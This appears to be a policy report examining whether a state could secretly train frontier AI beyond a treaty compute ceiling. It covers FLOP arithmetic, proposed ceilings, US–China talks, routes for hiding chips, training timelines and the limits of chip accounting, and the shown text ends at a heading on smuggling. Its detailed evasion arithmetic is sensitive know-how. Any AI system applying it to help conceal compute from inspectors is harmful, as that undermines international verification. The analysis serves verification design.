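# Could a State Secretly Train Frontier AI Beyond an Agreed Ceiling?

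## What it means to break a ceiling on AI training in secret

A ceiling on AI training is a limit, agreed between states, on how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Several groups of researchers proposed such ceilings in 2025, mostly because they feared that companies or governments would build systems humans cannot control. A state that stopped alone would just let others take the lead, so the proposals ask rivals to stop together. But the states whose participation matters most also have the chips, the engineers and the motive to continue in secret, so each has reason to distrust the others.

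A secret program is a state-run effort to train beyond the ceiling while the state claims to comply. If a government instead renounces the agreement and trains openly, the difficulty is stopping it rather than detecting it.

### How training works and how to measure it

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. To set the weights, the training software runs a batch of text through the network, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual one, calculates which way each weight should move to improve the prediction, adjusts all the weights slightly, and repeats with the next batch. Developers call this long first phase pre-training. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using narrower material or rewarding good answers,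 until the model is useful for particular work.

The computation in training is nearly all multiplication and addition, and there is too much of it for any single chip to finish in a useful time. Developers of frontier models (those at or near the best available) therefore spread the work over thousands of specialized chips. The chips must keep combining their partial results, so they need very fast links, which are easiest to get by putting all the chips in one place.

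One such multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip. Chip speeds are commonly compared with that of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100e.

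No real run reaches that speed for long, because chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilization. The size of a run is then:

total FLOP = number of H100e × 990 trillion FLOP/s × utilization × seconds of running

Sixteen H100e at 50% utilization, for example, get through about 7 × 10^20 FLOP a day, and would need four years to reach 10^24.

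Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so a limit on abilities would tend to take effect only after someone had built a dangerous model. A limit on computation, measured in FLOP, can apply earlier, because developers have to plan computation in advance and run it on expensive, specialized hardware that outsiders can count. A numerical limit also avoids disputes about wording. The draft's precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The draft requires developers to count either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so nobody can make a run look smaller by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

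A ceiling set in FLOP limits the computation used to train a model, but not the model's ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year as algorithms improved. A state could therefore comply with the ceiling and still train better models every year, so their draft also restricts some AI research.

### The ceilings on offer

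Proposed ceilings on training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, sets the ceiling at 10^25. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set it at 10^27. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 paper by Koopmanschap and Barten from the Existential Risk Observatory, compares the four. The conversions to H100e below are simple division.

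| Proposal (all 2025) | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring from | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Clusters above 16 H100e only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e); licence from 10^17 (about 100) |
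| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e); licence from 10^18 (about 1,000) |

Scher and colleagues estimate that training R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both 2025 models would have exceeded the lowest ceiling but not the next one. The highest ceiling would allow runs 200 times larger.

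The 16-chip rule in the strictest draft goes further than a register by banning any group of more than 16 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Chips count as one group if they share a site, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a job together. The rule is meant to make an illegal run on unmonitored chips impractically slow, and it does so for a run of 10^24 FLOP. It works less well for the lower limit on post-training, which exists because a state could improve a model trained before the agreement. Sixteen H100e at half speed would pass that limit, 10^23 FLOP, in about five months.

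The lower the ceiling, the smaller the program that can break it. Breaking a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days at 40% utilization takes roughly 300 H100e, while breaking one of 10^27 takes roughly 300,000. The larger program is an industrial complex. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can find most facilities of about 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and the smaller program is far below that size. More states could also afford it.

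This probably favors a high ceiling for the first few years. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. The parties would then have to lower the ceiling to keep the same protection, and would end up policing small facilities anyway. How long a high ceiling stays useful depends mostly on whether restrictions on research hold, and research is harder to monitor than chips.

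### What states have agreed

As of early December 2026, no ceiling on AI training is in force between states. The closest thing to a negotiation is a track between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues consider both countries' participation essential to any agreement.

At their Washington summit in late September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House gave no date for opening the channel, and according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, it remained unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought this might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan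 AI incident channel*. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agenda of shared testing methods and a direct alert line, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments set the next session for 27 November, as the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, citing Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump called safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" a positive thing. When a reporter asked what they would be,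 he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

Nothing in the reported terms limits the size of a training run or lets one side inspect the other's data centers, and neither government seems eager for such measures. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reports. Chinese government advisers at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow development, though they favored working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The question of whether a state could cheat therefore concerns an agreement that governments might sign later, under more pressure than they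 feel now.

### Three routes to a breach

Koopmanschap and Barten divide an inspectorate's work into three problems, building on a grouping in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each problem corresponds to a way a state could cheat.

One way to break the ceiling is to train the forbidden model at a declared site, a data center that the state has reported and opened to monitoring. The state tells inspectors that the chips are doing something allowed, such as answering users' questions with an existing model. Inspectors could film the machines with tamper-proof cameras, measure power draw and network traffic, build reporting functions into the chips, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, they can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten judge these measures technically sufficient, but they assume that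 somebody carries them out properly, and they leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Ensuring proper enforcement is much of the difficulty when the suspect is the government that controls the building.

A state could also divert new chips before they are recorded. Inspectors would have only a few companies to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Monitors at these companies could follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and the parties could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten add that secret factories cannot yet make frontier chips. This argument is strongest for a state that buys its chips abroad. China is building its own chip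 industry, though Bessent calls it "probably many years behind", and a state with factories on its own soil can also influence the production figures.

The remaining route uses chips that already exist when the agreement begins. Each state would declare its stock, but a cheating state would omit some chips and run them at an undeclared site. In public data, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations could resolve this, since Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. They thought in 2025 that large secret state facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change as governments recognized the stakes. A long negotiation would give a state time to build up a reserve before signing.

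Koopmanschap and Barten expect this last route to be the first that inspectors can no longer detect as the ceiling falls. On the other two routes, inspectors start from chips already listed or factories too large to miss, but here they have to find buildings they don't know about. Tracking new chips would limit the damage if it works, because the hidden stock could not grow after the agreement takes effect and would shrink as chips fail. If some new chips are diverted despite the tracking, the state also has to house them at an undeclared site, or at several small ones linked by a network.

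### Suspicion, detection and proof

A rival state can suspect, detect or prove a secret program. It suspects one when the evidence still has a reasonable innocent explanation. A small building that draws 10 megawatts day and night may house AI chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines and smelters have the same flat demand. A gap in the chip accounts may come from bad bookkeeping. The rival detects a program when its evidence is strong enough to conclude that the program exists. It has proof when the evidence convinces others, including governments that lack the rival's intelligence and would rather not believe it.

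Without proof, a rival can still point more satellites at a suspected site or demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice. After detecting a breach, it can impose its own sanctions or resume its own training. It needs proof mainly to persuade other countries to act with it, and proof may be hard to get if the suspect has a say in the procedure. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a council that at first consists of the United States and China approves challenge inspections and takes its proactive decisions by consensus. If that rule covers inspections, either country could block a visit to its own territory. The other would have to rely on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection. Spy agencies are often reluctant to publish what they learn this way because it exposes how they learned it.

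The wording of the agreement also affects how much an accuser must prove. If the agreement only limits FLOP, the accuser has to show that a run took place and how large it was, which probably takes records from inside the program. Under the 16-chip rule, an undeclared room with more chips than that is a breach whatever the chips were doing, so a photograph and a chip count might be enough. But the rule also creates many petty violations. A laboratory that keeps three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building without reporting them commits the same violation as a secret state program.

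Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves, and a false alarm could push them to do the latter. A late alarm may be no use, because the state can copy the trained model, which is a file, and store it in many places before a rival finds the building. Rivals therefore need to detect the run before it finishes, and they have far more time to do so if the program needs three years than if it needs three months.

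## How much computing and time a secret program would need

The time a run takes follows from the formula for its size:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100e × 990 trillion FLOP/s × utilization)

At 35% utilization, one H100e performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A state with 10,000 of them would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 of them about 334 days, or 10,000 of them about nine years. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, assuming the chips never stop.

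| Size of run | 1,000 H100e | 10,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 33 days | 3 days | 8 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 334 days | 33 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9 years | 334 days | 33 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 91 years | 9 years | 334 days |

The 35% utilization is an assumption, and a secret program's could easily be lower. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume 40% for an American national project. At 15%, the run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100e takes 78 days instead of 33, and the run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100e takes more than two years. At 40%, the runs take 29 and 292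 days. Low utilization can therefore more than double the training time, but the choice of ceiling affects it far more.

A state using newer chips has fewer to hide. If each chip is four times as fast as an H100, 2,500 of them can do the work of 10,000 H100s in the same time. Training in 8-bit arithmetic can also shorten the run. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the computing behind AI, uses the 8-bit figure to define an H100e in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A state that trained in 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve its time, to about 17 days for 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2 model this way and got a speedup of only about 1.5 times, according to Denain and Wu. A ceiling that counts raw operations, like the one Scher and colleagues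 drafted, would still cover such a run, but inspectors would have less time to notice it.

### The largest runs so far

Developers have already trained models above the lower ceilings. Epoch AI identified 33 models, most released by mid-2025, whose training probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26. Grok 4, a 2025 model, had the largest known run in Epoch AI's summary, at about 5 × 10^26. A secret program with 100,000 H100e could match that in five and a half months, while one with 10,000 would need four and a half years.

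Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published how much computation they used for training, so the available figures are guesses. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guesses about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, on the basis that 200,000 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations in three months. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, uses the same figure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. If any of these estimates is roughly right, the largest runs have reached the highest ceiling anyone has proposed.

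The open industry also has far more hardware than a hidden site could hold. The largest data center Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100e and could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about three weeks. A state that controlled a data center that size and renounced the agreement could therefore do in weeks what would take a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e nine years.

Outsiders can estimate a run's size fairly well if the developer publishes two numbers. *Limite 1B* (2026) and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) both use the standard rule:

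training FLOP ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, and only the active ones count toward the total. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and that it trained on 33 trillion tokens. At about six operations per active weight per token, pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

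Without those numbers, Epoch AI infers the size of a run from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. It does not use the method for models that reason at length before answering. A rival that obtained a secretly trained model could therefore test how capable it was, but would struggle to show from its performance that the state had passed a particular ceiling, because an unusually efficient recipe would give results much like those of a larger run.

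### What the final run leaves out

Before the final training run, developers train many small models to compare designs, then somewhat larger ones to see whether the best designs still work at scale. Some attempts fail. DeepSeek's engineers found that one promising design, which changes how information passes between a network's layers, often made training numerically unstable as they added layers. They had to constrain it mathematically before they could use it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has argued that such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. The article also notes that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller rivals, although xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any other model. Some observers blame its algorithms. A state that relied only on running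 many chips for a long time could get similarly disappointing results.

Developers also use chips to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by existing models, and to do reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one pass through the network to write the answers, one to run them through a reference copy of the model, and a full training step to update the weights. At two operations per weight for each pass and six for the training step, each token takes ten operations per active weight, compared with six in pre-training.

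Reinforcement learning also leaves much of the chips' capacity idle while the model writes answers. Denain and Wu put utilization at 5% to 20% in their main text, but at 1% to 10% in their appendix. If a state pre-trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and then uses a tenth as much for reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning takes 12 days on 10,000 H100e at 10% utilization, more than a third as long as pre-training. At 1% utilization, it takes almost four months. A program's chips can therefore be busy for much longer than one would expect from its FLOP total.

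Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development spending on computing went to the final runs of released models. (Here "final run" includes post-training.)

| Company | Period of spending | Computing for R&D | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

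The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu do not break it down further, and companies rarely disclose how they allocate their computing. The shares are based on spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP actually performed. But spending is the more useful measure for a secret program, which has to house its chips even when they are idle.

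If the same ratios held for a secret program, all its work would take 4 to 10 times as much chip time as the final run. With a final run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100e, the program would take five months to a year, compared with 33 days for the run alone. With a final run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100e, it would take four to ten years.

These figures are probably too high for a state that copies others. A company at the frontier has to find out what works, while a follower can read papers, study rivals' models or train on their answers. MiniMax fits this pattern. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models to learn from them. But Z.ai, also behind the frontier, had a share close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

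Much of the experimental work also doesn't need to be secret. Before the agreement takes effect, all of it is legal. Afterwards, experiments below the ceiling may still be legal at declared sites, unless the parties also restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose. A well-prepared state could save its hidden chips for the runs it cannot do anywhere else.

### Better algorithms

The threefold yearly saving from better algorithms is a central estimate, with a plausible range of twofold to sixfold according to Epoch AI. Much of the progress comes from modest gains that multiply. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published a new way to pass information between a network's layers that matched the standard design with 20% less training computation, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Five independent gains of that size would together cut the computation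 needed about threefold. A secret program could also use published methods like this one.

Better algorithms also make it pointless to start a very long run. Suppose a run would take T years with today's algorithms, and algorithms improve by a factor g each year. A state that waits w years before starting then needs T ÷ g^w years for the run, so the whole effort takes

w + T ÷ g^w years

If T is long, this total is smallest when the state waits until the run would last 1 ÷ ln(g) years, which is about 11 months for g = 3. Epoch AI also counts improvements in chips, about 1.35-fold a year, which shortens the limit to 8.6 months, with a range of 6 to 14 months.

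If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, a state facing a nine-year run on 10,000 H100e would finish soonest by waiting a little over two years and then training for 11 months. It would reach the same ability after three years, compared with about four years if progress is twofold and two if it is sixfold. The chips can stay switched off during the wait, using no electricity and giving off no heat, but they would still be missing from the state's accounts. The delayed run would need only about 10^26 FLOP, so it would break a ceiling of 10^25 but not one of 10^27.

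The shortcut depends on algorithms continuing to improve. If an agreement stopped the relevant research everywhere, g would fall toward 1 and a secret program would gain nothing by waiting. It could employ its own researchers, but a small team is unlikely to match the whole field. A ban on research would therefore slow secret programs as well as legal ones, if it held.

### Starting from a finished model

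A state could build on a model that has already been trained. DeepSeek published V4-Pro's weights, so anyone can download a model that has had nearly 10^25 FLOP of pre-training, about ten times the lowest proposed ceiling. DeepSeek places V4-Pro roughly three to six months behind the best closed models of the time on reasoning tests.

The last stage is post-training. DeepSeek trained separate specialists from the pre-trained model for subjects such as mathematics and coding, first on good examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. Others can do this work on different hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes full post-training of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips. If a state added 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, 1,000 H100e at 10% utilization would need about four months. Pre-training a comparable model on the same chips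 would first take most of a year.

It is uncertain how much ability a state could add this way, because no public figure shows how far post-training can lift a model without more pre-training. Every rival can download the same weights, so the state's lead would have to come entirely from the extra training. If the agreement counts each run separately, a state could also train in installments, each below the ceiling. Counting earlier runs would require someone to reconstruct a model's whole training history, which developers don't report consistently. *Limite 1B*, for instance, compares models whose estimates cover different stages of training, and its figure for its own model excludes reinforcement learning.

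Stolen weights could save much more. If the guesses for the largest 2026 models are right, a thief would gain the equivalent of 100,000 H100e running for 11 months and avoid the experiments that came before. At one byte each, 1.6 trillion weights take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. The theft alone would only let the thief catch up with the victim, but if the agreement has stopped everyone else, even modest further training would put the thief ahead. A ceiling on training does not by itself prevent this, because copying a file takes almost no computation.

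### From decision to trained model

A program has to collect chips, prepare a site, install the chips, find a training recipe that works, train the model, and refine it. How long it takes to collect the chips depends on where they come from, so the table below starts once the state has them. It covers one program aiming at 10^25 FLOP and another aiming at 10^27.

| Stage | 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100e | 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100e |
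|---|---|---|
| Prepare the site, install chips | 4 to 16 months | 4 to 16 months |
| Experiments | 1.5 to 5 months | 15 to 51 months |
| Pre-training | 1 month | 11 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 12 days | 4 months |
| Total | 7 to 23 months | about 3 to 7 years |

The building times come from Berg and Ho, who note that xAI built its first Colossus cluster in just over four months, although people usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. Neither project was secret, and builders who have to hide their work will probably take longer. The upper figures for experiments use MiniMax's ratio of experiments to final runs, and the lower ones assume a good copyist uses only as much chip time on experiments as on the final run. Reinforcement learning again uses a tenth of the pre-training FLOP, at 10% utilization. All of these figures are rough, and no government has published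 a comparable plan.

A state can shorten the timeline in the table by doing work before it signs. If it has already installed the chips and tested its training recipe, only the last two stages remain, which take about six weeks for the smaller program and 15 months for the larger one. Rivals who start looking on the day the agreement takes effect might have only that long to find the program.

More money and chips cannot shorten every stage of training. Berg and Ho point out that scaling up usually involves test runs that have to happen one after another, because each informs the next. They suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected. A secret program that jumped straight from small experiments to 10^27 FLOP would risk finding out months later that the run had gone wrong.

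### Small and slow, or large and fast

For a given run, halving the number of chips doubles the training time. At 35% utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes 40,000 H100e about 12 weeks, 10,000 about 11 months, and 2,500 almost four years. A program with fewer chips draws less power, needs fewer people and fits into a less conspicuous building. But it takes longer, which gives satellites, informants and inspectors more time to find it. A larger share of its chips will also break down and more of its staff will leave before the run ends, and the government may change its mind.

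A state that cuts its program to a quarter of the chips needs four times as long, so its overall risk of discovery falls only if the chance of discovery in any given month falls by more than three quarters. That could happen if the new site is too small for satellites to pick out. It probably won't happen if the main danger is a defector, because even a small program needs a core of people who know what it is for. Developers save copies of the weights during training, so a program can stop for an inspection and continue afterwards, though training then takes longer.

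Without an agreement, a slow program would be close to useless, because the computation used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year and the program would fall behind. A working ceiling holds everyone else back, so a state that takes three years to exceed it can still end up ahead, and it can gain more the better the others comply.

Berg and Ho estimated that an open American effort with Apollo-scale spending could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using around 27 million H100e. A secret program with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would have less than 1% of that computing power, and what it could do with it would depend heavily on better algorithms and borrowed weights. The state would also have to obtain even that many chips without anyone noticing they were missing.

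## Obtaining the chips without leaving a gap in the accounts

Chip accounting is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips located

A secret stock of chips would leave a gap of the same size if inspectors knew all three numbers on the right exactly. They will only have estimates, so a state can hide as many chips as the error in those estimates allows. It could keep chips back before the agreement starts, divert them on the way to their buyers, or make them itself.

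### From the lithography machine to the server

An AI chip begins as a blank silicon disc called a wafer. A lithography machine prints a circuit pattern on it with light, other machines etch the pattern and add new material, and the plant repeats this layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine makes by firing a laser at droplets of tin. Less than 1% of the light's energy reaches the wafer. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from a Washington think tank, puts the cost of the early EUV machines at more than $100 million each. ASML is still the only supplier. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints coarser lines. Manufacturers can print finer patterns with these machines through multi-patterning, which splits one pattern into several overlaid exposures, but each extra exposure takes machine time and adds a chance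 of misalignment.

The finished wafer holds dozens of identical processors, and the share of them that work is the yield. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants in the world that make cutting-edge ones. (Scher later co-wrote the treaty draft with the 16-chip rule.)

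A processor also needs memory that can feed it data quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a base that connects them. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a comparable scale or yield. Finally, companies such as Supermicro and Dell build the packaged chips into servers, typically eight to a machine, and sell the servers to cloud companies, resellers and other customers.

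Inspectors can count the chips because few companies are involved in making them and each company's figures have to fit the next one's. Every packaged chip of a given model uses the same number of HBM stacks, so an inspector who knows the memory deliveries can estimate the number of chips without trusting the packager. To falsify the total, a state would need companies in several countries to give matching false figures. Companies competing for chips would probably also notice if a large batch went missing, because supply is so short. TSMC and the main HBM suppliers say they are severely oversubscribed in 2026, and some customers offer twice the normal price to secure supply, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington.

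After packaging, the supply chain widens to thousands of buyers, resellers, freight companies and cloud providers. Most known cases of diversion happened at this stage.

### How accurate the count has to be

If a hypothetical state has 5 million H100e and inspectors can account for them only to within 2%, the state can hide 100,000 H100e without anyone being able to tell the shortfall from record-keeping errors. The table shows the training time that corresponds to each size of accounting error, using the earlier calculations for 35% utilization.

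| Error in the count | H100e hidden | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100,000 | 3 days | 334 days |
| 0.2% | 10,000 | 33 days | 9 years |
| 0.02% | 1,000 | 334 days | 91 years |

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would require even more accurate counting. A state could exceed it in about a hundred days with 300 H100e, which is 0.006% of the hypothetical stock of 5 million, and inspectors are unlikely to count that accurately. At low ceilings, then, chip accounting can limit the size of a secret program but can't rule one out. The same percentage error also hides more chips in a larger stock. IFP estimates that about 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and a 2% error in counting that share would be roughly 300,000 H100e.

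Some of the error comes from chips that break. If 2% of the invented state's chips fail in a year and it reports 3%, it can hide 50,000 H100e. Inspectors could prevent this by requiring it to hand over the failed chips. Converting chips into H100e can also introduce error. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has about 15% of an H100's computing speed, while its newer B200 is worth about 2.5 H100e. A state that listed 1,000 B200s as H20s would hide about 2,350 H100e without changing the number of chips in its register.

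The count also depends on which chips the parties agree to include. Scher and Thiergart use the definition in US export controls, which is based on a chip's performance and whether its maker markets it for data centers. They warn that if developers learned to train large models on pooled gaming cards, the parties would have to monitor consumer hardware, which would seriously intrude on privacy. They think informants or intelligence services would probably notice a state buying enough gaming cards to do this.

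Inspectors don't have to check every chip on a state's list. Scher and Thiergart suggest that they visit declared sites and look for a random sample. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of exposing the fraud, but if only 0.02% are missing, the same chance requires a sample of about 15,000. Sampling is therefore an easy way to catch a state that has moved listed chips elsewhere. But it can't reveal chips the state never listed, because every chip on the list will be where it should be. To find those, inspectors need an independent figure for the state's total number of chips.

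### Stock set aside before the agreement

The best public figures for the total come from Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) explains that Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have sold or deployed, then divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own research on large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

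Koopmanschap and Barten give their figures in chips, but the unit is almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI says that Google's roughly 5 million H100e are a quarter of the world's total, which would make the total 20 million. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, gives the same total in H100e. Inspectors would have to find physical chips, and their number is different. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, for instance, which equal only 224,000 H100e.

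The 4.5 million are untraced mostly because nobody published who bought them, and their owners include ordinary companies with nothing to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

That bound is too high in that a single government could probably collect only a small part of the untraced chips, which belong to many owners in many countries. But it also leaves out chips that Epoch AI has traced, which a government could take too. If a government told a domestic company to leave 50,000 chips out of its declaration, Epoch AI's figures would still list the company as their owner but would not show where they were. Epoch AI says it attributes ownership without strict legal or financial criteria.

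The figure for China also leaves out some chips. It covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei products, and the chips ChinaTalk lists from other Chinese designers, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, total about 200,000 H100e. It also excludes smuggled chips, so many of those are probably in Epoch AI's data under whichever foreign company first bought them.

A state that wants a reserve can buy chips while that is still legal. Between October 2022 and October 2023, US rules banned Nvidia's best chips from China but allowed the A800 and H800, versions with slower links. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought the equivalent of about 155,000 H100s in these chips that year. Washington then tightened the rules, and Nvidia designed the H20 in response. In 2025, IFP objected in *The H20 Problem* to orders by three Chinese companies for more than 1.3 million H20s. These were open purchases by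 commercial buyers, but they show that a few firms can quickly build up a large stock when they expect to use it.

At the 2025 price implied by the 16-chip rule, about $31,000 per H100, a reserve of 100,000 would cost about $3 billion, which a large state can afford. Getting the chips is harder. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) explains that production now limits how fast anyone can expand, and that new factories take years to build. A reserve would also keep chips from the state's own companies, which will complain if they are short of computing power.

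Rivals could make a reserve harder to hide by requiring Nvidia and other sellers to open their records for the years before the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China deal, which relies on this. The group thinks investigators could find the biggest data centers from their size and power use and trace the other chips through customer records. It expects them to track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 H100e today, and more as the world's stock grows. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a discussion of the plan's supporting research, one participant gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100e for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection.

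Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a system like this still depends on trust, because each side must believe the other's first declaration of its computing power. He is right about chips that a state made at home or bought through intermediaries. For other chips bought abroad, the seller's records give a partial check, although they name the first buyer, who may not be the present holder.

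### Smuggling and diversion

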